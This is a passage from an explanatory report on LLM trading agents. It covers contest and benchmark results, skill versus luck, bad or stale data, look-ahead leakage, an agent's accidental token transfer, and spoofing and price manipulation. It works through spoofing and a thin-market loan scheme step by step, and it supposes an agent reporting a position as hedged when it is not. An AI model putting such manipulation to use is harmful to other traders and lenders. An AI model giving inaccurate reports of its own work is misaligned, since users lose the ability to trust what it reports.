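| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

The figures vary a little between reports. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62 percent, compared with the 59 percent given here. DeepSeek had led earlier in the contest.

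If these accounts had an annual volatility of 100 percent, which is plausible for crypto trading with borrowed money, the standard deviation over 17 days was about 22 percent. Qwen's gain was then about one standard deviation, less than the 1.3 expected from the best of six agents without skill. The four big losses were about two to three standard deviations, which is harder to explain by luck alone. But if the four models made the same bet at the same time, their losses are not four independent results.

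A second contest, Season 1.5, ran for two weeks and ended in early December. ForkLog reported that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12 percent and made money in all four competitions, while GPT-5.1 came second. Earlier versions of Grok and GPT had taken the bottom two places a month before. The newer versions may be better traders, but the rankings would also change like this if luck mostly determined them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) calls such contests tournaments rather than measurement programs, and notes that they publish profits and losses without detailed data on how the agents operated.

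*LiveTradeBench*, a larger and somewhat longer test, ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025, on 15 American stocks and funds and ten Polymarket contracts. All 21 made money in stocks, with returns between 1.8 and 6.3 percent, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return but lost 34 percent on Polymarket. Across the models, the correlation between Sharpe ratios in the two markets was close to zero.

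GPT-4.1 had the highest Sharpe ratio in stocks of the 21 agents, at 2.64, but over 50 days that gives a t-statistic of only about 1.2. The lowest ratio was 0.60, which makes the gap between best and worst 2.04. The agents picked from the same stocks, so their returns probably moved together. Even with a correlation of 0.9, 21 equally good agents would show an average gap of about 2.7 by chance. The delay test described earlier is also weak evidence of skill in stocks, because acting two days late slightly improved returns there.

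*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a live benchmark called Agent Market Arena. The benchmark combined four agent designs with five models, and each pair made one decision a day on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether from 1 August to 30 September 2025. The paper concludes that LLM agents consistently outperform buying and holding the asset.

Their own results for Tesla don't support this. Holding the stock returned 46.9 percent, while the best agent returned 40.8 percent. The agent had a higher Sharpe ratio, 6.47 against 6.00, but a Sharpe ratio measured over two months has a standard error of about 2.4, so the difference could easily be luck. Even holding Tesla passes a significance test, because a ratio of 6.00 over two months gives a t-statistic of about 2.4. To show skill, an agent therefore has to beat a portfolio with the same risks.

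Qian and colleagues also conclude that an agent's design matters more than the model inside it. One design, HedgeFundAgent, had the same results with all five models, including a 29.15 percent loss on Tesla. They attribute this to coordination among its many sub-agents, but results identical to two decimal places suggest that changing the model never changed a trade. If so, the five results amount to one trial. The model seemed to matter a great deal for another design, TradeAgent, whose Tesla return ranged from −39 percent with GPT-4.1 to +22 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

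More recent trials were also short. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* had ten models trade currencies for six weeks. Qwen, Kimi and Seed earned the most, while DeepSeek, which came second in the first Alpha Arena, was among the bigger losers. Qwen did well in both, but two short contests in different markets are weak evidence. A Qwen model also had the lowest stock return in *LiveTradeBench*. *AI-Trader* (2025), a live benchmark covering American stocks, Chinese stocks and crypto, found that most agents had poor returns and that their performance depended heavily on market conditions.

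### Which differences between models survive

Wang's study is better suited to separating skill from luck because it could repeat the same market many times. Six models traded simulated accounts of $100,000, choosing once a week among the 56 large stocks. The 91 runs covered three periods: the rising market of 2026 up to 11 November, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

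Wang divided each run's return into parts:

return above cash = beta × market return above cash + returns from investment styles + alpha + noise

Beta measures how much a portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to rise or fall half a percent when the market moves 1 percent. The style terms cover tilts toward small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. Alpha is the average return left over, which might reflect skill.

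No run had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79. This is weak evidence that any single run lacked an edge, because the standard error was about 7.2 percentage points a year and an alpha had to reach around 14 percent to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is stronger evidence, since it was −2.3 percent a year with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1, which almost rules out a useful edge.

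Returns alone would have been misleading. In 2022 every model lost less on average than the S&P 500 fund, which fell 18.6 percent, but the agents held only 44 percent of their money in stocks on an average day.

Individual trades provide more evidence than a single yearly return. Wang compared 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trades made in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. On average, a run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. The stocks the agents sold beat the index fund by 0.32 percent over the next five days.

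The agents' use of news fits Black's description of noise trading. All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with positive news, but the news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the next five days' return relative to the index fund. In a separate test with two of the models, removing the headlines lowered the total return by 0.3 points, and replacing them with another company's lowered it by 2.2. Both 95 percent intervals included zero. These results cover only large American stocks and agents without private data. News may take longer to affect the share prices of smaller companies.

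Wang's results don't support a ranking by return either. In 2026 the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart, not much more than the 5.2 points that typically separated two runs of the same model. More runs would average out the variation in the models' answers and could show which model did better in 2026. But every run would use the same 2026 market, so the results couldn't show which model will do better in 2027.

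*AlphaForgeBench* avoids the variation between runs by having models write a strategy as code, which then trades the same way every time. This produced a stable ranking of six models over 633 requests and seven assets, but the ranking comes from one stretch of past prices.

The models differ more reliably in how much risk they take. GPT-5.6 Luna had an average beta of 0.35, 0.29 and 0.30 in Wang's three periods, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.70, 0.46 and 0.47. In *LiveTradeBench*, Llama 4 Scout kept more than 20 percent of its money in cash, while GPT-5 almost always kept less than 10 percent. Even a short trial can measure these differences, because they are visible in the account every day.

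### When a steady score means inactivity

If noise misleads agents, adding more of it should worsen their results. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering past cryptocurrency prices in three ways and comparing agents' results on the altered and original prices.

| Level | Change to the data |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Noisy | Random price changes with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and occasional spikes to three times normal volume |
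| Meta | Noise combined with altered trends and false breakouts |
| Adversarial | False signals aimed at common trading rules |

The score, out of 100, combines total return (35 percent), Sharpe ratio (30 percent), win rate (20 percent) and drawdown (15 percent). According to the paper's summary, 8 of 13 models scored about 33 at every level. The detailed results list only 12 models, 7 of them in this group. The model missing from the detailed results appears to be a version of Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning switched on. None of the eight models' scores changed by more than two points between levels.

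This pattern doesn't prove resistance to noise and manipulation, because an agent that never trades would produce it too. Its return and drawdown are zero whatever happens to prices. An agent that buys once and holds would also have a fairly steady score, because random changes in between barely affect the return from start to finish. Yuan and colleagues think the models probably did one or the other. They infer this from the flat scores, but the number of trades would be more direct evidence.

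Gemma3-27B, a small model from Google, scored 62.7 on the original prices, the best result of any model, but 34.2 on the noisy ones. Whatever it was using in the price data stopped working when noise was added. Oddly, it did better against the deliberate false signals, scoring 55.2. Yuan and colleagues ran each model only once, on six crypto tasks, so part of this variation may come from the model's own randomness. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored between 45 and 50 at every level, which the researchers interpret as a stable but active strategy.

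Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score for finding financial information by 26 points but its crypto trading score by only 0.3. The paper concludes that longer reasoning does not help with trading. But if the model hardly traded with or without extended reasoning, the comparison can't show whether it would help an agent that does trade.

*TraderBench* also tests models on options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The models scored 80 to 93 on calculating a position's possible profit and loss, but 18 to 53 on the "Greeks", which measure how an option's value responds to changes in the share price, time and volatility. The average gap was 54 points.

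Yuan and colleagues describe this as a gap between concepts and calculation, although working out a profit or loss is also calculation. The models averaged about 70 on choosing and explaining a strategy, which is closer to a test of concepts, and 34 on the Greeks. They had access to an options-pricing tool, so the researchers suspect that the models gave it wrong inputs or misread its output. Newer models may do better.

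An error in the Greeks can leave a position exposed when the agent has calculated that it is hedged. Suppose an agent owns 1,000 shares and wants to offset small price movements with put options, which gain value when the share price falls. If the options gain 50 cents per share covered when the price falls by a dollar, the agent needs options on 2,000 shares. If it wrongly calculates a gain of 80 cents, it will buy options on only 1,250. It would report that the position was hedged but would still lose about $375 for each dollar the share price fell.

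## Late, wrong and mislabelled data

The agent in the hedging example miscalculated from correct market data. Bad data can also cause errors, even when an agent calculates correctly. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, concludes that outcomes depend more on data quality as trading models become more autonomous.

### Four faults and their checks

Bad data can lead to an order in at least four ways, and a check that catches one will often miss the others. The table uses an invented company whose shares trade at $10, and an agent that buys when shares look cheap and sells on bad news.

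| Fault | Example | What the agent does | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A database shows earnings of $10 a share, but the company earned $1 | Buys, because the share looks ten times cheaper than it is | Compare the figure with the company's filing and with last year's figure |
| Correct value, but late | The company cut its forecast at 9:00, and the feed shows the old one until 9:20 | Buys on the old forecast | Compare the time of the figure with the clock |
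| Correct item, wrong date | A profit warning from 2019 carries today's date | Sells | Find the first publication, and compare figures in the text with today's |
| Wrong record of its own account | The agent's notes show no shares, but it owns 500 | Buys 500 more | Read holdings and open orders from the broker before and after each order |

Large errors are the easiest to catch. If a company previously earned $1 a share, a rule that flags any figure more than double the previous one would stop a mistaken $10 but let through a mistaken $1.10. A second source helps only if it collected the figure independently, but many websites republish the same supplier's data.

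The model can also supply the wrong value itself, by answering from memory instead of looking the figure up. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) studied why language models' forecasts differ from the market's. The main cause was confident but incorrect recall of facts, and a model did better when it identified a fact as one it lacked. Builders can reduce this risk by having ordinary code fetch every figure that affects an order.

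Software cannot tell from a price's age alone whether it is out of date. A twenty-minute-old price for a small company's shares may still be current because they haven't traded since, but a price that old for Nvidia during trading hours almost certainly means that the feed has stopped. Software therefore also needs to check when the feed last sent any data.

### United Airlines, September 2008

United Airlines' parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the Chicago Tribune published an article about it on the 10th. Early on Sunday, 7 September 2008, the article appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Single Web Hit Led to UAL Glitch, Tribune Says*, the owner said a single visit had put the article on the list, at an hour when the site had few readers.

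*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives the log of Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for Google News. The link was not in the list at 1:17 a.m. Eastern time but was there at 1:36, so the crawler followed it. The article had no dateline. The only date the crawler found was 7 September 2008, at the top of the page, and Google News indexed the story as new.

Nothing happened for about 33 hours. On Monday morning, an employee of a small research firm, Income Securities Advisors, ran a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*. The employee posted a summary to Bloomberg terminals, the data screens that many professional traders use. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, a staff report of the Federal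 Reserve Bank of New York, reconstructed what followed:

| Eastern time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | | $12.30 |
| Monday, 10:53 a.m. | The summary reaches Bloomberg terminals | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | Bloomberg's own news service runs a headline citing the article | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
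| 11:16 | Bloomberg runs the airline's denial | |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Monday's close | | $10.92 |

*UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2008) puts the first denial at 11:06 but gives the same times for the summary and the halt.

At the lowest price, United had lost about $1.2 billion in market value. Shares in four other large US airlines fell 26 to 32 percent at their worst. Carvalho and colleagues also used the stock market, an airline index and the oil price to estimate what United's share price would have been without the story. The shares returned to that level only on the seventh day. They tested several explanations for the delay, including reduced liquidity, and found no evidence for any of them.

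An agent that sold 100 shares at $4 during the fall and bought them back at the close would have lost $692. Even an agent that read no news could have made that sale if its rule was to sell whenever a price dropped sharply.

This happened without anyone lying. The newspaper's list correctly showed a story that somebody had opened, and the date at the top of the page was correct for the page. The crawler recorded the only date it found. The research firm summarized a real article, and Bloomberg labeled the summary as outside material. The traders who sold responded sensibly to news that would have been terrible if it had been new. A filter built to catch hoaxes like the Emulex press release would have found no deception in the United article.

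Checking the story against other sources could also have failed, because a trader who saw it on Google News, the Sun-Sentinel site and a Bloomberg terminal would have been looking at the same article three times. Tracing the article to its first publication would have shown that it dated from 2002. The share price in the text was another clue, since it was 97 cents when United was trading at around $12. Out-Law News quotes a statement from the newspapers' owner that the readers' comments below the story were dated 2002 and that apparently nobody who passed it on had read it.

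An LLM agent with the full text and a current quote could compare the two prices in seconds. Testing an agent on this article would prove little, though, if the model recognized the famous false story from its training data. Many agents receive only headlines. The software in Wang's benchmark marks a headline as confirmed if it also appears in an SEC filing, in the company's own release, or at two independent outlets. The United story would have failed the first two tests and passed the third only if the software had counted copies of one article as independent reports.

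### Recording when a fact became known

A date attached to a fact can refer to the period the fact describes, the day someone published it, or the day it entered a database. Point-in-time data record when each version of a fact first became available, so a test on past data can show an agent only what it could have known at the time.

Suppose a company announces in May that it earned $1.00 a share in the first quarter. In August it finds an accounting error and revises the figure.

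| Period described | Earnings per share | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.00 | 5 May, 4:05 p.m. |
| January to March | $0.60 | 10 August, 8:00 a.m. |

The correct figure for a decision is the latest one with a "known from" time before that decision. On 1 June this is $1.00, so an agent that buys companies earning at least 80 cents a quarter would buy. On 1 April there is no figure yet, although the quarter is over.

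Many databases keep only the latest version. A backtest on such a database would use $0.60 for June, not buy the share, and avoid the fall that probably followed the August announcement. A real trader could not have acted on that figure in June. A live agent that sees only "earnings $0.60, updated 10 August" can make a related mistake and may take it for a bad second quarter.

A test that matches news to prices by date can let an agent trade at a price set before the news came out. For example, a headline from 4:05 p.m. has the same date as that day's 4:00 p.m. close. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys for one day after good earnings news and bets on a fall after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade in 2026 when the test matched headlines by date and traded from close to close, but lost 0.067 percent when it matched them by publication time and traded from the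 next open. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

LLM agents that saw the evening's headlines early gained nothing when their orders still filled at the next morning's open, because the opening price already reflected the news. Their total return was 1.4 percentage points lower than with correctly timed news, and the 95 percent interval for the difference included zero. Filling orders at realistic prices therefore protects against some errors in dating the news.

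The list of companies in a test can also reflect information from after the test period. Wang's 56 stocks are the largest American companies as of 2026, and nobody knew in 2020 which companies those would be. Holding equal amounts of all 56 in 2020 returned 40.1 percent, compared with 17.2 percent for an S&P 500 fund.

One way to find such leaks is to replace every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and rerun the test. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, there is a leak. Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs to test this check. In the 2026 runs, it missed every leak that lasted only a day, because none of the chosen days fell on the agents' weekly decision days. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 leaks.

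### Models that have read the outcome

Perfectly dated data don't remove look-ahead leakage if the model's training text covers later events. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that is told it is September 2008, given the economic data of the time and asked for trading ideas. Even if the data stop there, the model's training text describes how the financial crisis unfolded.

The usual test compares an agent's results before and after its model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five published agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021, when the market returned 13.8 percent, and in the second half of 2024, when it returned 13.4 percent. Their total returns were 50 to 72 percent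 lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower.

Li and colleagues also asked three models 2,000 questions about prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Accuracy averaged 85 percent on exact prices, where an answer within 1 percent earned full marks, and 93 percent on how the market had reacted to events. In another experiment, they changed the prices, news or company figures given to the agents, and between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same. The researchers take this as proof that the agents were reciting memories, but the predictions of an agent that answers "buy" whatever it reads would also stay the same.

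According to the paper, almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff. That is hard to reconcile with another of its tests, in which TradingAgents returned more than buying and holding on all six assets from July 2024 to June 2025, also after the cutoff. One year of returns on six assets doesn't prove skill, but it suggests that the agents' results varied more between tests than the paper's title implies.

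*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) tested strategies that included simple trading rules, which use no future information, and commercial "Pitinf" models, which were designed to exclude information from after January 2020. Each strategy traded the same five technology stocks for six months in 2021 and six in 2024.

| Strategy | Return, Apr–Sep 2021 | Return, Jul–Dec 2024 | Change relative to buy and hold |
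|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 25.3% | 24.8% | |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 46.1% | 23.7% | −21.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 21.3% | −17.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 28.8% | −15.3 points |
| Pitinf-Large | 31.3% | 32.1% | +1.3 points |
| Buy recent winners | 33.3% | 30.5% | −2.2 points |
| Buy recent losers | 20.7% | 9.4% | −10.8 points |
| Random weights | 11.4% | 0.6% | −10.3 points |

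The ordinary models lost all or most of their lead over buying and holding. But two strategies with no memory also fell more than ten points behind, so the two markets differed in ways that the similar buy-and-hold returns don't show. The models declined more than those strategies did, which makes some leakage likely, but the test can't show how much. The agents also changed their portfolios only once a month, so each period contained about six decisions.

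Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, object to the before-and-after comparison itself. Four leading models failed this test on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Models legitimately know more about the world near their cutoff, and fresher background knowledge improves forecasts even without a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest alone can't separate the effects of fresher knowledge, leakage and skill.

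The paper proposes two ways around the problem. The first is to look for a sudden drop in scores at the model's training cutoff. Such a drop points to leakage, because background knowledge should go out of date gradually, while memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff. The second is to compare the model with a matched one that never saw the outcomes, which can measure leakage from earlier periods. These methods showed a sign of leakage at the cutoff in one case, but no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five other models whose scores had looked suspicious in the simple comparison.

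If an agent performs worse after its model's training cutoff, the cause may be outdated knowledge or a contaminated backtest. Either is bad news for someone deciding whether to fund the agent, since a live agent always trades after the cutoff. The cause matters more to the builder, because supplying recent documents can help a model with outdated knowledge but doesn't make a contaminated backtest more credible.

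A model can also remember an outcome without using it. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for windows after its cutoff. But showing it the companies' names did not improve its forecasts. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 points more than agents that saw aliases, but they also held more stock, and their stock picking was no better. Wang warns that these results may not hold for agents asked other questions.

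Telling the model to ignore later events is not a reliable fix. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models often reproduced past values almost exactly, despite such instructions and despite masking. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell whether something they know dates from before or after a given day. It also warns that web searches restricted to old pages still return later material, because page dates are unreliable and new text can appear under an old date, the reverse of the United Airlines error.

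Live trials avoid the problem but take years to show skill. Builders who want a longer test can use models trained only on text from before the test period. They can also audit their existing model, which costs $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model, according to *HindsightBench*. Having the model write a fixed strategy is not enough, because a model that has memorized which stocks soared can build that knowledge into the strategy.

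### An agent wrong about its own wallet

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger on X about $440,000 in cryptocurrency instead of the intended few hundred dollars. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000 a few days earlier. Accounts disagree about the cause. Boston 25 News blames a misread instruction, as does the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary. The crypto news site ChainCatcher suggests that a decimal error turned an intended transfer of 52,439 tokens into one of 52,439,283, though it also reports the developer's explanation.

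That explanation comes from *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a first-hand account by pashpashpash (Pash). Strangers had created a token named after the agent and given the agent 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money online. Then its session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new session.

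The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts to a file before it shortens a long conversation. The crash bypassed that step, and the agent had never written down that it owned the 52 million tokens. In the new session it read its old conversations and picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but it didn't work out what the wallet held. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, then worth about $320 in total, the agent bought roughly $300 of its own token. It checked the balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent everything.

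Pash had access to the agent's logs, and his version explains why the transfer emptied the wallet. The decimal theory fits less well because, at the token's value in the transfer, 52,439 tokens would have been worth about $440, more than the stranger had asked for. Nobody has independently verified Pash's account, but it is the most detailed and best supported.

Reading the balance from the source, the check recommended earlier for brokerage accounts, would not have been enough here. The agent did read it, and the number was right. It needed the balance from before the purchase as well:

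tokens bought = balance after − balance before

This would have given about 36,000 tokens instead of 52 million.

A trading agent can place the same order twice when a connection fails. Suppose it orders 500 shares, receives no reply and orders again. If the first order did reach the broker, the agent now owns 1,000. It can prevent this by checking its open and completed orders before it retries, or by giving both attempts the same order number if the broker rejects duplicates.

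The $440,000 figure is the token's last price multiplied by the number of tokens, which overstates what anyone could have received for selling that many in a thin market. According to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

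## False orders and forced prices

The errors in the last section were accidents, but a price can also mislead an agent because someone deliberately moved it or filled the order book with orders they never meant to execute.

### Ordinary trading and manipulation

Almost every trade moves a price a little, so a price move alone is not evidence of manipulation. Suppose a pension fund needs cash and sells 700 shares of the small company in the earlier order book. It sells 300 at $10.00 and 400 at $9.99, and the best bid falls to $9.97. The fund wanted to sell, and the lower price on the last 400 shares cost it $4. It may legally split the order into small pieces to hide its size. The same sales would be manipulation if the fund made them to push the price down, for instance because it also held a contract that paid out if the price closed below $9.98.

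A market maker who constantly cancels orders is another hard case. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that traders cancel 95 percent of limit orders on Nasdaq, and that the median order lasts less than a second. Market makers cancel so that faster traders can't trade against their stale quotes. Unlike a spoofer, who hopes nobody will trade against the order, a market maker is willing to trade at the quote while it stands.

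American law uses intent to distinguish manipulation from honest trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines manipulation as intentional conduct that deceives investors by controlling or artificially affecting a price. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, quoted in Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), defines spoofing as placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades. A trader who places an order in good faith and then cancels it has not spoofed. Prosecutors can rarely observe intent, so they infer it from patterns, such as a trader repeatedly cancelling large orders as soon as their small order on the other side has traded.

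European law puts more weight on the effect. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades, orders and "any other behaviour" that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers conduct that holds a price at an artificial level. An authority doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to mislead, but the trader can defend an order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. Both systems allow the pension fund's honest sale. The European test makes it easier to act against a program that produces misleading orders nobody planned.

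### How a false order misleads a program

Many trading programs estimate demand by comparing the number of shares wanted with the number offered:

imbalance = (shares wanted − shares offered) ÷ (shares wanted + shares offered)

The result runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers. Suppose a spoofer owns 200 shares of the small company and offers them at $10.04. The book then has 1,300 shares wanted and 1,200 offered, an imbalance of 0.04. The spoofer now adds a false bid for 5,000 shares at $9.99:

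| Shares wanted | Bid | Ask | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $10.00 | $10.02 | 200 |
| 5,400 (5,000 false) | $9.99 | $10.03 | 300 |
| 600 | $9.97 | $10.04 | 200 (the spoofer's) |
| | | $10.05 | 500 |

The imbalance rises to 0.68. A program that buys whenever the figure exceeds 0.5 sends a market order for 700 shares and pays $7,021. The spoofer sells it the last 200 of those shares for $2,008, when they would have brought $2,000 at the best bid, and then cancels the false bid. If the program sells its 700 shares to the real bidders, it gets $6,996 and loses $25.

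The spoofer also risks having to buy the stock. The real bids for 700 shares at $10.00 and $9.99 were there first, so the exchange would fill those before the false bid. But a sale of more than 700 shares would have started to fill the false bid, and a large enough sale could have left the spoofer owning about $50,000 of stock. False orders therefore usually stand just behind the best price and don't stay long. Wang and colleagues show an alleged episode that lasted 0.6 seconds.

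An LLM agent that needs minutes to decide will usually miss such an episode. It can still be harmed if it fetches the order book while the false bid is there and spends the next four minutes reasoning about "strong demand", or if it relies on a faster tool that trades on order imbalance.

How much an agent loses by ignoring order book imbalance depends on the stock. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the top three levels of the book predicted the next second's price for five Nasdaq stocks on one day in 2012. For Microsoft, a shift from a balanced book to one with only buyers predicted a rise of about half of the half-spread, or a quarter of a cent on a $30 share. For Apple, Amazon and Google, the predicted move was at most 3 percent of the half-spread. An agent that holds shares for days loses very little by using the book only to estimate its trading costs.

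The best-known spoofing case is that of Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader. On 21 April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged him with 22 criminal counts. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the charges, he used a program to place about $200 million of orders that appeared to bet on a fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. He did this shortly before the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and quickly rebounded. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission concluded that his orders had caused significant imbalances in the order book, but later researchers have doubted that they caused the crash. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts his profit at $40 million. When he pleaded guilty in 2016, he agreed to forfeit nearly $13 million, the part of his gains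 he admitted came from fraud.

### Spoofing traders that learn from the order book

Court cases show what a spoofer did, but not what prices would have been otherwise. A simulation can run the same market with and without the false orders. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) presented an early model of this kind, and the 2021 paper of the same name extended it.

The model has one asset, whose underlying value changes randomly but tends to return to an average. Either 28 or 65 traders arrive at random times over 10,000 steps, each with an imprecise estimate of that value and private reasons to buy or sell. "Zero intelligence" traders ignore the order book and ask for a random profit margin. "Heuristic belief learning" traders study recent orders to work out which price offers the best combination of profit and chance of trading:

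chance that a bid succeeds = signs of success ÷ (signs of success + failed bids at that price or higher)

Suppose a share is worth $10.10 to a trading program that learns from recent orders. Those orders give 8 signs that a bid of $9.98 would succeed and 2 that it would fail, so the expected gain is 80 percent of 12 cents, or 9.6 cents. A bid of $10.01 has an estimated 90 percent chance of success and an expected gain of 8.1 cents, so the program bids $9.98. A spoofer then bids for 200 units at $9.99, and nobody sells to it. The program eventually counts these as 200 failed bids. The estimated chance of success at $9.98 drops to 8 in 210 and the expected gain drops to about half a cent, so the program bids $10.01 instead.

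In the simulation, the spoofer kept a false bid for 200 units one price step below the best bid, in a book that otherwise held an average of 12 or 30 units on each side. Wang and colleagues compared 20,000 pairs of runs in each setting. Prices rose in every market where some traders learned from the book, and rose more when there were only 28 traders. In those smaller markets, the learning traders together lost an average of 184 units of profit, about 1 percent of the most that all traders could have gained. The traders who ignored the book gained 19 units by selling to the learning traders at inflated prices.

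In another version, the spoofer also bought one unit cheaply and later sold it. In the smaller markets, this strategy made an average of 206.1 with the false orders and 201.8 without them. In the larger markets, it averaged 50.5 with them and 46.3 without. The differences are small but statistically significant, and a spoofer with more than one unit to sell could presumably gain more.

Traders can protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring the order book. When Wang and colleagues let traders who knew a spoofer was present choose their strategies again, fewer learned from the book, but in most settings some still did. What these traders learned from honest orders was worth more than what they lost to the spoofer, and they also made prices more accurate for everyone. A market can therefore stay open to spoofing even when all its traders know about it and respond sensibly.

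Wang and colleagues propose that exchanges hide the best one or two price levels on each side of the book. If the exchange hid one level in the table above, traders would see bids only from $9.99 down. A spoofer would have to place its order further from the prices where trades happen and couldn't see how many orders were ahead of it. In the simulations, hiding levels greatly reduced the distortion and sometimes made spoofing unprofitable. Honest traders gained overall when the asset's value was fairly stable, but when it fluctuated a lot, hiding even one level cost them more than spoofing did. Wang and colleagues also designed learning traders that ignore the price levels where false orders are most likely, or that adjust their final price to correct for bias.

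Others have suggested a fee for each cancelled order. Market makers would pay most of these fees, so they might quote less and return to the market more slowly after a crash.

### Thin markets

Gu and colleagues extended the model by adding a market maker and varying how closely and densely it quoted, to create nine markets with different liquidity. They also gave the spoofer better ways to choose the price of its real sell order. Spoofing made money in all nine markets, but much less in the liquid ones. The spoofer did best asking 10 price steps above the asset's estimated value in the most liquid market, but could ask 140 steps above it in the least liquid.

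A market maker's orders weaken spoofing in two ways. Its low asks are evidence that a modest bid can succeed, which offsets the false evidence of failed bids. They also compete with the spoofer's own sell order, so traders fooled into raising their bids buy from the market maker first.

An earlier simulation by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found that liquidity helps spoofers because they can complete their trades faster. Evidence from real accounts fits the findings of Gu and colleagues better. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the Korea Exchange in which Lee and colleagues could link each order to an account. The study found that spoofers preferred volatile shares in small companies whose managers disclosed little. Retail agents that look for overlooked small stocks or new crypto tokens trade in these same conditions.

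In a thin market, a manipulator may be able to force the price with real purchases alone, without false orders. This is profitable when something valuable depends on that price. Suppose a lender values an account's tokens at $1 million and lends up to half their value. If the owner spends $2 million buying more tokens and the price rises tenfold, the original tokens count as $10 million and support a loan of $5 million. By never repaying the loan, the owner comes out $2 million ahead even if all the tokens become worthless, since the losses are the $2 million spent and the original $1 million. In a market ten times as deep, the same price rise might cost $20 million, and the scheme would lose money.

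### Mango Markets

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a crypto trading and lending platform run by smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions without anyone's approval. Mango valued its customers' positions using a price feed from three outside exchanges. According to US regulators, Eisenberg built a large position on Mango that would gain value if MNGO, the platform's own token, rose. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges until its price had risen more than tenfold in about half an hour. Mango's software valued his position at the inflated price and let him borrow other customers' deposits against it.

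He later returned $67 million in a settlement with the platform's governing organization, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, and maintained that his actions were legal.

Mango's feed accurately reported a price at which people had traded. Using three exchanges instead of one did not help, because MNGO was thinly traded on all of them. A second source protects an agent from a forced price only if the price on that source is expensive to move. The amount recently traded at a price is often a better indication of whether it was forced than the number of websites that show it.

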